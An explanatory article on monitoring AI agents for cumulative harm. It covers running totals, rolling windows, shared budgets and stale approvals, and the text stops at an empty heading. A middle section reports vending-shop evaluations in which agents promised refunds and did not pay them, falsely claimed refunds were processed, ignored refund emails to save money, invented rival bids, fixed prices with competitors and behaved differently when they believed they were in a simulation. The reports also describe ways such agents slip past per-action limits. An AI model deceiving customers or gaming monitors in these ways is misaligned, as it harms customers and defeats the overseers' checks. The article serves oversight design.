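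Rules about long-run averages are also hard to check, because later decisions can always offset earlier ones. An agent that refuses 10 of 100 claims from one group and 30 of 100 from another could refuse 30 and 10 of the next 100 from each, so that both groups have 40 refusals in 200 claims. The owner therefore has to either fix a period for the comparison or settle for an estimate. The monitor in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes a sequence of outcomes and estimates a range that contains the value of the fairness measure with high confidence.

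Enforcing equal treatment is harder than detecting unequal treatment. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) calls a hyperproperty enforceable only if some mechanism is both sound and transparent, meaning roughly that it prevents violations and doesn't change acceptable behaviour. Suppose the agent has paid one customer and is about to refuse another with a matching claim. A gate could detect the conflict, but the comparison doesn't establish which decision was wrong, and if it was the payment, the money has already been sent.

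### Giving the check the history

A check can detect cumulative harm if it reads what the agent has already done, as the automaton above does. But its verdict then depends on the history, so it is no longer a per-action check and does not refute the argument.

The change creates work that a per-action check avoids, because somebody has to maintain the day's total and decide which purchases belong in it. That work remains even if the request includes the total. A check could reach the right verdict from "paper, $90, with $180 already spent" alone, but only because the $180 summarizes earlier purchases. If the agent supplies that figure and has lost count, the check will rely on the wrong total.

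*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at Google that allows each new step only if the steps so far, including the new one, could still be part of a permitted sequence. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, so the agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then permit a payment only if the recipient and the amount appear in last week's entries.

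The researchers then asked which attacks the rules would still permit if an attacker fully controlled the agent. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks, Sapien's rules excluded 62–85% of the attacks, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. This comparison probably overstates how much the history alone adds, because a list of tools ignores amounts, which even the shop's $100 limit restricts.

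Each Sapien policy also covers only one task. If the shop treated every refund as a new task, the history would start empty each time, and 60 refunds of $50 could still go through. A check with memory can enforce a daily limit only if its memory covers the whole day.

### Setting smaller limits

An owner who doesn't want to store anything could lower the limit on each purchase. If the agent makes at most ten purchases a day, a cap of $25 keeps its daily spending to $250 or less. But the cap also forbids every $90 purchase, even on a day when the agent buys nothing else. Even if the owner expected only three purchases a day, the cap would have to be $83.33, which is still too low for the boxes.

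Schneider describes this trade-off in general terms. Enforcing a stricter rule that implies the original one also enforces the original, but it may forbid acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, an owner could forbid all purchases to keep the agent within the daily limit.

The $25 cap also works only if the agent stops at ten purchases. An eleventh at $25 would bring the total to $275. To prevent that, the software would have to count purchases, which means keeping a record of past actions. If the number of purchases is unlimited, no cap above zero can guarantee that the total stays within the limit.

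The numbers are worse for the shop's other actions. To keep 60 refunds within $500 a day, the owner would have to cap each at $8.33, and after a van crash nearly every customer would have to wait for the owner to approve a refund. To keep 15 daily price rises within 5% overall, the owner would have to limit each to about 0.325%, or 6.5 cents on a $20 product. The agent could then take weeks to pass on a supplier's ordinary price increase.

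Lower limits on each action make more sense when the agent's normal actions are small. A $25 cap would hardly restrict a shop that only buys $10 rolls of tape. A runaway agent would take longer to do serious damage under that cap, but the shop would still need to count purchases to be sure of the total.

### Charging each action for the risk it adds

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Hao-Hsuan Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, instead proposes charging an agent for the risk in each action before the action goes ahead. This looks like a per-action control, and Chen proves that an agent can't lower its total charge by splitting a large action into smaller ones, as long as they all fall within a defined boundary.

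The charge depends on a running total, *E*, which here is the money the agent has spent so far. A function Φ(*E*) gives the total charge due at that level of spending. A purchase of *x* dollars then costs

Φ(*E* + *x*) − Φ(*E*)

which is the charge due after the purchase minus the charge due before it. As an illustration, let Φ(*E*) be *E*²/1000, so that the charge rises faster as spending grows:

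| Purchase | Spent before | Spent after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, $90 | $0 | $90 | $8.10 − $0 = $8.10 |
| Tape, $90 | $90 | $180 | $32.40 − $8.10 = $24.30 |
| Paper, $90 | $180 | $270 | $72.90 − $32.40 = $40.50 |

The charges add up to $72.90. The $8.10 and the $32.40 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only Φ(270) − Φ(0). This is called a *telescoping* sum. The charges would also total $72.90 for one purchase of $270 or 27 purchases of $10, so the agent gains nothing by splitting. If the formula used only the size of each purchase, the charges would total $24.30 for the three $90 purchases and $2.70 for the 27 small ones.

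But the charge on a $90 purchase depends on how much the agent has already spent, and could be $8.10, $24.30 or $40.50. If charges never fall as spending rises, only a flat rate both prevents the agent from gaining by splitting purchases and works without anyone knowing the total. At 10%, for example, every $90 purchase incurs a $9 charge. The third purchase, however, then incurs the same charge as the first, so the charge can't be used to detect that the agent has broken the limit.

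Chen adds a gate that allows an action only if its charge fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts the charge. In the illustration, a budget of $62.50 corresponds to spending of $250. After the boxes and tape, $30.10 is left, so the gate stops the paper, which costs $40.50. A running total would give the same result, because the remaining budget is also a record of past purchases.

In practice a firm would have to estimate the risk of each action, and the budget guarantee holds only if none of the estimates is too low. If there is a 95% probability that none is, there is at least a 95% probability that the true charges stay within the budget.

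The boundary is probably the weakest part of the scheme. It specifies whose actions count together, over what period, and in which category and currency. If the agent bought the paper through a second account with its own total, the charge would fall from $40.50 to $8.10. Chen acknowledges that an agent can escape the charge by splitting its actions across sessions, companies or other agents, unless the boundary includes them. The total must also be up to date before the gate checks the next action. Chen claims only that the accounting works under these assumptions, not that the charges would make agents behave better.

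### Relying on the agent to behave well

A good agent might prevent cumulative harm by keeping its own count and stopping after two purchases. An owner could reasonably prefer this to any check, but would still need some way of knowing that it's working. A per-action check approves every $90 purchase whether the agent is careful or careless, so a month of approvals is no evidence of which kind the shop has.

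Past good behaviour may not last, either. Tiffany and colleagues point out that, on long tasks, an agent can drift from its goal or misread a tool's output even when no one attacks it. If that happened to the shop's agent halfway through the month, the per-action check would keep approving the purchases.

### What history does not guarantee

Per-action checks are still the right way to catch violations contained in a single action, such as the $5,000 refund on a $50 order, and they don't rely on a stored total that might be out of date. A limit on each action also reduces the loss when detection is slow. If a monitor needed 30 bad refunds before it raised an alarm, the shop's $100 limit would cap the loss at $3,000.

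A monitor therefore needs the history to enforce some rules, but having the history doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Zhu and Wang compared their own system with a simpler one that tracked the sequence of actions. The simpler system blocked every bad sequence it could represent, but it blocked nothing in 11 cases where the violation depended on something outside that sequence, such as whether earlier information was still current. Their full system allowed no violations in 48 test cases and completed all 48 harmless counterparts, although they also built the tests.

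Tracking an agent's history can also cause mistakes that a per-action check would never make. In an earlier version of his system, Fernandez counted all of an agent's activity together. Frequent harmless operations in one area raised the agent's risk score in an unrelated, higher-stakes area, and the system denied valid requests. He fixed this by keeping separate counts for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. But in a later test, an attacker who knew the scoring formula could keep every request within the rules and so never trigger the system's limits.

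The shop's owner could have the same problem without an attacker. An agent that spends $249 on supplies every day stays under the $250 limit, so a monitor that resets its total each morning will never raise an alarm, even though the agent will have spent $7,470 after 30 days.

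## What AI agents did when they ran shops for months

The invented shop shows that cumulative harm can get past a per-action check, but it doesn't show whether real agents cause such harm. Much of the evidence on that comes from tests in which language models run small vending businesses. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, has run these tests for weeks or months at a time, first in simulation and later in real offices. Most of the agents' actions involved only a few dollars, so the results depended more on the agents' habits than on any one decision.

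### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth: its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold goods at their purchase price.

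The models of early 2025 were erratic. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, well above the $844.05 of the one person who tried the task. But its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, the agent wrongly thought its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that the business was closed. It then tried to contact the FBI because the simulation kept charging the $2 fee.

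OpenAI's o3-mini went through long periods in which it moved on to the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers. A single idle day would not justify blocking the agent, since any shopkeeper can have a quiet day and it costs only $2. But 100 of them cost $200 in fees, plus the earnings lost by not keeping the machine full. Harm of this kind comes mostly from what the agent doesn't do, so a per-action check has nothing to examine.

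### A simulated year with refund requests

Vending-Bench 2 added customers who demand refunds, dishonest suppliers, and deliveries that arrive late or not at all, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Each run lasts a simulated year, and each model gets five runs. The main score is now the average amount of money the agent has at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts.

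The agent still starts with $500. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' results on the fan site Claude World, reports that the agent is instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents sell at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

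### A refund promised but not paid

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026 with an average of $8,017.59, beating the previous best of $5,478.16 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one of Claude's runs, the agent agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The business magazine Inc. describes what is probably the same case, in which the agent offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the agent falsely told a customer it had processed a refund.

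The agent promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it. This harm is visible in a single case, since breaking the promise was wrong however the agent treated everyone else, so it isn't cumulative. A per-action check could still miss it, because the message promising the refund was proper and the agent then took no action to check.

To catch this, the owner only has to compare two records from one customer's case, the agent's message and its payment record. Software can look for the payment as soon as the agent writes that it has sent the money, but if the agent writes only that it will send the money, the owner also needs a deadline for the payment.

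### Refund requests refused or ignored

The same model, Opus 4.6, also made a habit of not paying refunds. According to a news report carried by Radio Royal, it took credit for saving hundreds of dollars through a strategy it called "refund avoidance". If most refunds were about $3.50, saving even $200 would have taken about 57 unpaid refunds.

Andon Labs later compared Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still made more money in the Arena. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) lists lying about refunds among the tactics the company had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model.

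Whether Opus 4.7's refusals count as cumulative harm depends on whether the claims were valid. If the items were faulty, as Andon Labs' description suggests, each refusal was wrong by itself, and someone who read any one case carefully could see that. The owner of a real shop often can't tell whether an item was faulty, because a customer who reports a stale sandwich has usually thrown it away. The refusal rate is then the main evidence, as it was for the claims without photographs, because an agent that refuses several hundred claims and pays none has almost certainly stopped considering them.

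GPT-5.5's record wouldn't entirely reassure a real owner either. Paying every claim was reasonable if every item was faulty, but real customers would eventually learn that the shop never refuses one.

Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. At $3.50 per refund, Opus 5's total would cover two refunds in six simulated years, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would cover 187. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes), because there was no clear penalty.

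A refund gate would not have caught the ignored emails, because an agent that ignores an email never asks to issue a refund. A check on every refusal would also miss them, because the agent hasn't refused anything. To find the problem, the owner would have to go through the customers' emails and count those that got no reply.

### Discounts in a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a real shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers roughly the first month. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were milder than those in Vending-Bench 2. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

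This agent erred in the opposite direction. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee's joke request had started a craze for metal objects such as the cube, and the agent quoted prices for these without researching them, so it offered some below cost. The shop lost money over the month, and its net value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

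A check that compared price with cost could have caught each below-cost sale of the cubes individually, provided somebody had recorded the cost when the stock arrived. Repeating the mistake only increased the loss, as when a faulty loop pays the same refund ten times.

The discounts are a better example of cumulative harm. The agent offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. To see why this matters, suppose a snack costs the shop $7 and normally sells for $10. With the discount it sells for $7.50, which is still above cost, so a check on the sale would allow it. The effect on profit depends on how many customers get the discount:

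| Customers with the discount, out of 100 | Profit on 100 sales |
|---|---|
| None | $300.00 |
| 5 | $287.50 |
| 99 | $52.50 |

Any one of those discounts might be a sensible way to win a loyal customer, but giving one to nearly everyone in effect cuts the shop's price to $7.50, even though no one decided to lower it.

The agent agreed with the employee's criticism and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. The agent had to keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once. An agent may forget its sales and its decisions to change, which is a practical reason not to rely on it to monitor its own record.

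The agent lost money through generosity, but also through missed opportunities, which a gate can't do much about. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer mentioned that the refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free.

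### What changed when the agent could see its costs

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the following months, when the business added shops in New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It could also check prices and delivery times in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. Prices rose and waits got longer, but few weeks now ended in a loss.

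The cost figures may have helped, since an agent that knows it paid $60 for a cube has less reason to sell it at $50. But we can't tell from the results how much difference the cost figures made by themselves, because Anthropic changed many things at about the same time. It moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and improved the instructions. Anthropic lists the forced research among the changes that helped most. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

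Anthropic also gave the shop agent a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Part of the manager's job was to rule on lenient treatment of customers, which the shop agent had to request beforehand. The manager denied over 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shop agent and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots. Such a reviewer will probably find the same excuses persuasive, hundreds of times over if it judges each request separately.

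After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An owner who monitored only discounts would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic doesn't give the dollar amounts, so it isn't clear whether customers got more or less in total. It's easy to see how they could have got more:

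| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 each | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
| Refunds of $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 30, costing $300 |
| Total | $300 | $340 |

With these invented amounts, the shop gives away $40 more than before, even though discounts fell sharply. A monitor would have to add up everything the agent gives to customers, whatever the agent calls it.

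The manager's messages also show why software should do the arithmetic. One message gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 error was harmless in a motivational message, but an error like it could do harm in a running total.

### Which failures a check could have caught

The failures in these shops differ in how much a monitor would have to know to find them:

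| What the agent did | Would a check on that one action object? | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Priced a metal cube below cost | Yes, if it knows the cost | The price |
| Promised a refund and didn't pay | No | That customer's messages and payments |
| Ignored refund emails | No, since there is no action to check | A count of emails with no reply |
| Refused every refund request | Only if it can tell that a claim is valid | The share of requests paid |
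| Gave nearly every customer 25% off | No, if the price stays above cost | The share of sales with a discount |
| Let day after day pass without restocking | No | A long period with no orders or sales |

In phase two, the shop agent also made some harmful decisions that a reviewer who knew the law could have stopped without knowing anything else about the shop. An employee asked the agent to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The agent and its manager were both ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The agent also tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

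In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Almost any limit on single purchases would have blocked one payment of that size, but not the same amount split into many small instalments.

### What a final balance hides

Vending-Bench 2 and the 2026 rounds of the Arena both score an agent by the money it has at the end. This has an advantage over checking actions, because the total reflects every small decision, including decisions to do nothing. An agent that leaves its machine empty for three months scores lower, even though it did nothing wrong on any particular day.

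But the balance covers only the shop's money. When an agent keeps $3.50 that it owes a customer, its score is $3.50 higher, so the test rewards the harm. Ordinary accounting would treat a promised refund as a debt and subtract it from what the business is worth.

The effect on the score is also too small to notice. TechFeed gives the final balances in the July 2026 Arena round as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The refunds TechRepublic reports work out at about $109 a run for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.42 for Opus 5, a 77-fold difference. If Opus 5 had refunded as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, its balance would have dropped by roughly $108, or 1.5%. It would still have come second, far ahead of Kimi K3, so the difference in refunds couldn't have been detected from the ranking alone.

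Treating customers better doesn't reliably go with a higher or lower balance, either. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and had higher balances than the Claude models that didn't. Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception in Opus 4.8, apart from some price agreements with competitors, but its balance was much lower than Opus 4.7's. This was mainly because it paid suppliers too much, charged too much for Coke, and often left its machine mostly empty.

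These ordinary skills probably account for most of the differences between models. Opus 5 has the record average in the single-player test, $11,181.87 according to TechFeed. TechRepublic attributes this figure to the competitive test, which looks like a mix-up. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, so even the record is less than a fifth of that estimate. An agent can gain far more by negotiating well than by withholding refunds, so a rising score is almost no evidence of how it handles refunds.

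Large successes can also offset large errors in a shop's final balance. An agent that earns $12,000 and loses $4,000 of it to a fraudulent supplier ends the year with the same $8,000 as an agent that earns $8,000 and loses nothing. The first shop's owner needs to fix the supplier problem but can't detect it from the balance alone.

The choice of measure matters even when no agent misbehaves. In the first Vending-Bench, only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the original $500. A different run had the highest net worth. In that run, the agent kept ordering new products instead of using those it had in storage. A score based on cash would have ranked it much lower.

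### The instruction to do whatever it takes

A natural objection is that Andon Labs's instructions encouraged this behavior. An agent told to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance may reasonably conclude that it does not have to pay refunds. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, describes a harsher prompt in the Arena, which threatened to shut down agents that performed poorly. Agents could email a complaint to the management, but TechRepublic reports that every email got the same automatic reply and that nobody intervened.

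This is a good reason not to assume that an agent with ordinary instructions would refuse every claim. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had the same one and paid everybody. Models probably treat it more as permission than as a command, and some use that permission more than others. Many firms also want their agents to increase profits, and might write a nearly as blunt instruction without thinking about refunds.

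In Project Vend, the instructions were milder and the agent was too generous rather than too stingy. An owner can't know in advance which way an agent will err. A monitor that flags only high refunds, the check most owners would think of first, would have missed Opus 4.7's behavior.

### Agents that know they are in a simulation

Some of the models realized that the customers weren't real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the reasoning of another Claude model, which decided it was reasonable to skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that withholds refunds for this reason might treat real customers better.

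The bias could also make agents behave better in a simulation than they would in a real shop. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so out of fear of bad consequences. In some cases the model reasoned about what punishment the simulation might contain. An agent with that motive could behave worse when it believes nobody is watching.

Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and even though it knew it was in a simulation where no real insurer would lose money. Andon Labs suggests that the model may avoid misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that is most harmful, but stresses that this is speculative. If so, we would expect it to leave refund emails unanswered, since each unanswered email is easy to overlook.

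Real shops avoid the problem of simulated customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had by then installed seven physical vending machines, with AI agents making all the business decisions. But the machines were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, whose employees aren't typical customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent misbehave from the start, and when they began to lose interest, the company handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free. The agent's generosity therefore partly reflects how hard people pushed it. Customers of an ordinary shop would each push less, though there might be many more of them.

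### Few runs, and many versions

Five or six runs per model is a small sample, especially when the runs vary as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. The many refund requests within each run make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an agent decides in January to ignore refund emails and writes this in its notes, its next 300 failures to pay repeat that one decision, so six runs are closer to six observations than to several hundred.

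A difference as large as the one between paying none and paying all is still unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are more doubtful, because a change in settings alone can affect results a lot. Opus 4.8 made much more money when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest level to the next. The company says this happened because longer reasoning filled the agent's memory faster, so the agent had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often and forgot more.

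Other tests of the same model may also give a different impression. TechFeed notes that, a few days before the Arena results drew attention, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This is consistent with the refund findings, because ignoring an email isn't lying, but it's harder to reconcile with TechRepublic's report that Opus 5 invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers.

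An owner also can't assume that a new version of a model will treat customers as the old one did. In results published 12 days apart, Andon Labs found that deceptive negotiating had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 but was back in Fable 5.

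## Running totals, time windows and shared limits

The simplest trace-level design is a running total, like the one that enforces the shop's $250 daily limit on supplies. The owner could add one for refunds, so that any payment that would take the day's total past a limit is refused or sent to a person.

Suppose the owner sets a limit of $500 a day on refunds. On a normal day, the agent pays five valid claims of $50 each, or $250. If 60 of these claims arrive in one day, it pays the first ten and the limit blocks the rest. If most of the claims are mistaken, the limit reduces the payout from $3,000 to $500. But if the claims are valid because a delivery van crashed, the shop still owes the other 50 customers, so the software should send their claims to the owner instead of refusing them. Refusing a purchase usually does less harm, because the agent can buy the paper tomorrow.

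A $500 limit also leaves the agent $250 of slack on a normal day. It could pay an extra $250 by mistake every day, or $7,500 over 30 days, without exceeding the limit. A $260 limit would remove most of the slack but would interrupt the agent on any slightly busy day.

### Whose total, and of what?

The owner also has to decide whose actions to add together. If the shop runs three support agents, there are at least three options:

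| Who shares the $500 limit | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since each agent has its own | One agent that pays too much | Three agents that each pay $500, or $1,500 in all |
| Nobody, since each customer has their own | One customer who keeps asking | 60 customers who each ask once |
| The whole shop | Any day on which refunds pass $500 | One customer who takes $400 on a quiet day |

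Fernandez tested the first option by having several agents make the same kind of request about one shared resource. The system let each agent act twice before it sent that agent's requests to a person, so 100 agents could act 200 times. Fernandez counts this as a success because the agents gained nothing by working together. But an owner who wanted only a few such actions in total would need a count that all the agents share.

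One faulty agent or persistent customer can use up the whole shared limit of $500 by nine in the morning, and everybody else then has to wait for the owner. Adding a smaller limit for each customer, such as $150, makes this less likely.

*Market Access Controls*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes two ways for a firm to keep to an overall limit. The firm can set small limits that add up to a reasonable total, or it can sum activity across accounts and systems before each trade. In the shop, each of the three agents might have a $166 limit, which keeps refunds under $500 without a shared record. But an agent with $200 of valid claims would have to stop at $166 even if the other two had paid nothing.

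The owner must choose the *guarded quantity*, the number that the rule limits, just as carefully. If the total covers only one kind of concession, the agent can easily get around the limit by accident, by giving more of another kind. In Anthropic's office shop, refunds tripled while discounts fell. The owner must also decide whether returned goods reduce the total. If they do, the agent could buy $250 of supplies, return them and buy $250 more, and the shop would pay the return postage each time.

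### Limits that reset at midnight

Suppose the agent spends $250 on supplies in three orders at 11:55 pm, and another $250 at 12:05 am. It has spent $500 in ten minutes, but neither day's total exceeds $250. The price limit has the same gap. A product that opens the day at $20 can rise 5% to $21 just before midnight and another 5% to $22.05 just after, a total rise of 10.25% in a few minutes.

A *rolling window* closes this gap by adding up the previous 24 hours, whatever time it is. The table compares the two methods for an agent that makes four requests to spend $90:

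| Request for $90 | Spent since midnight | Spent in the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3:00 pm | $0, allow | $0, allow |
| Monday, 11:50 pm | $90, allow | $90, allow |
| Tuesday, 12:10 am | $0, allow | $180, refuse |
| Tuesday, 3:10 pm | $90, allow | $90, allow |

By Tuesday afternoon, Monday's first purchase is more than 24 hours old and no longer counts. The software could also compare each new price with the lowest price in the past 24 hours instead of with that day's opening price.

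A rolling window requires more memory, since the software must store the time and amount of every recent purchase instead of one number. It also needs a clock that the agent can't affect. In Peng's design, the system that holds the records supplies the time, because a request with the wrong time could make recent spending look old. People may also find a rolling limit harder to follow, because the money becomes available again gradually.

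A fixed reset makes more sense for a business that closes overnight than for an online shop that never closes. Matrix Executions (2022), a broker, describes a daily limit on the value of a client's orders that it resets overnight, before the next trading day. A client could still use one day's limit just before the close and the next day's just after the opening, but staff would have the night to notice.

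Neither kind of daily window covers spending over a month. The agent that spends $249 every day would pass both, so the owner might add a limit of $2,000 over any 30 days. After eight days the agent would have spent $1,992, and the new limit would stop it on the ninth.

### Counting requests instead of money

Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol counts how often an agent makes similar requests. In the test of 500 valid financial requests, each started with a risk score of 35, and the system approved scores up to 39. Three similar requests within five minutes added 15 points, raising the score to 50, and the system sent the request to a person. More than ten within a minute added another 20, raising the score to 70, and the system denied the request. After three denials, it blocked the agent completely.

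The system therefore let two requests proceed without human review, sent eight to a person, denied three and blocked the remaining 487. In the version without memory, every count was zero, so every score stayed at 35 and all 500 requests passed.

Fernandez built both the system and the test, and gave all 500 requests the same timestamp, so none ever dropped out of a window. Under the same rules, an agent that made one request every ten minutes would never trigger either count, and could make all 500 in about three and a half days.

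The test also doesn't show that the system was right to hold back 498 requests, because nothing in the workload made them harmful. After a van crash, a good agent might send dozens of similar refund requests within minutes. Counting requests wouldn't distinguish it from an agent stuck in a loop, and a $5 refund might use as much of the allowance as a $95 one.

### Two agents that share a budget

A total can also fail when several agents use it at once. The two simultaneous $70 orders that took the shop's spending to $310 are an example of what Peng calls *stale authorization*, in which a system acts on an approval after the facts behind it have changed.

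In Peng's example, a team has a limit of 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check finds 9 spent, allows 1 more | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check finds 9 spent, allows 1 more | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfers 1 | 11 |

Ordinary database protections may not catch this conflict. One transfer takes money from Alice's account and the other from Bob's, so a system that only prevents two programs from changing the same account finds no conflict, even though both transfers count toward the team's total. Including that total in each request doesn't help, because both requests can carry the same value, 9.

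One solution is a global lock, which lets only one action through at a time, from the moment the software reads the total until the payment is complete. This works, but agents with unrelated budgets have to wait for each other. Another is to write the spending rule into the payment code as a *transaction*, a group of database steps that either all take effect or all fail. This also works, but a manager who wants to change the rule needs a programmer to change the code that moves the money.

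### What counts as a correct result

Peng defines a condition called *policy-state serializability* for deciding whether a system has handled simultaneous requests correctly. Policy state means the stored facts that the rules use, such as the amount already spent. The condition holds if it is possible to list the finished requests in a single order such that:

- a request that finished before another began comes earlier in the list;
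- each decision is the one the rules would give for the policy state just before that request;
- each allowed action takes effect at its place in the list, and denied actions change nothing;
- following the list produces the same actions and the same final state as the real system did.

Let *S*ᵢ be the policy state before request *i*, and let *E* be the function that applies the action's change to that state. If the rules allow the request, the next state is *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*(*S*ᵢ, request *i*). If they deny it, the state stays the same, so *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ.

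There are only two possible lists of the two transfers. If A comes first, the rule allows it at 9 and then denies B at 10. If B comes first, the rule allows it and denies A. Neither list allows both transfers, so a system that ends the day at 11 has failed the condition.

The agents can work at the same time as long as the result matches one they could have reached by taking turns. The condition doesn't test whether the rule is sensible. A team with a limit of 10,000 credits could waste 9,000 of them and still satisfy the condition.

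### How MasuGate protects the total

MasuGate, the system Peng describes, locks only the facts a decision depends on. Each fact has a label, such as `team-budget:research`. The people who maintain the payment system declare which labels each rule may read and which each kind of payment changes.

When a request arrives, MasuGate locks the labels the request involves, applies the rule, and either records a denial or makes the payment and updates the total. It then releases the lock. Two payments from the research team's budget therefore go through one after the other, while another team's payment can proceed at the same time.

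Peng proves that this satisfies the condition if the labels cover every fact that the rules and payments touch. Omitting a necessary label breaks the guarantee, though extra labels only slow the system down. Every payment must also go through the system. If an employee pays a refund directly from the shop's bank account, MasuGate's total will be too low.

Payments through an outside company, which include many real refunds, are harder to protect because the shop's database can't control when that company sends the money. Suppose the connection fails just after the shop requests a $60 refund. The software can't determine whether the customer has the money, and so whether to count the $60 or try again. Peng suggests setting the amount aside first, then sending the request with an identifying number so that a repeat can't cause a second payment, and updating the total once the result is known.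 Peng leaves the design and testing of this for future work.

### When a person has to decide

The gap between a decision and its effect is much longer when a person has to approve the action. Suppose the owner wants to approve the first order from any new supplier. At 10:00, the agent has spent $170 of its $250 limit and asks to buy $80 of labels from a new supplier. At 10:30, it tries to buy $70 of tape from the usual supplier. The owner approves the labels at 11:00. If both orders go through, the total is $320, which is $70 over the limit.

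Peng calls this a *stale approval*, and compares three ways to prevent it:

| Method | The tape at 10:30 | The labels at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the total after approval | Allowed, so the total is $240 | Refused, despite the owner's approval |
| Hold other orders until the decision | Waits for the owner, and is then refused | Allowed, so the total is $250 |
| Reserve the money in advance | Refused immediately, since $80 is set aside | Allowed, so the total is $250 |

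All three keep spending within the limit. Rechecking wastes the owner's time if another purchase uses the money first, which could happen often in a busy shop. Holding can make the agent wait all morning for an answer about tape. Reserving gives the agent an immediate answer, but if the owner turns down the labels, the shop has refused the tape unnecessarily and the agent must ask again. A reservation should also expire, or a request that the owner never sees could tie up $80 all day.

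### Tests of MasuGate

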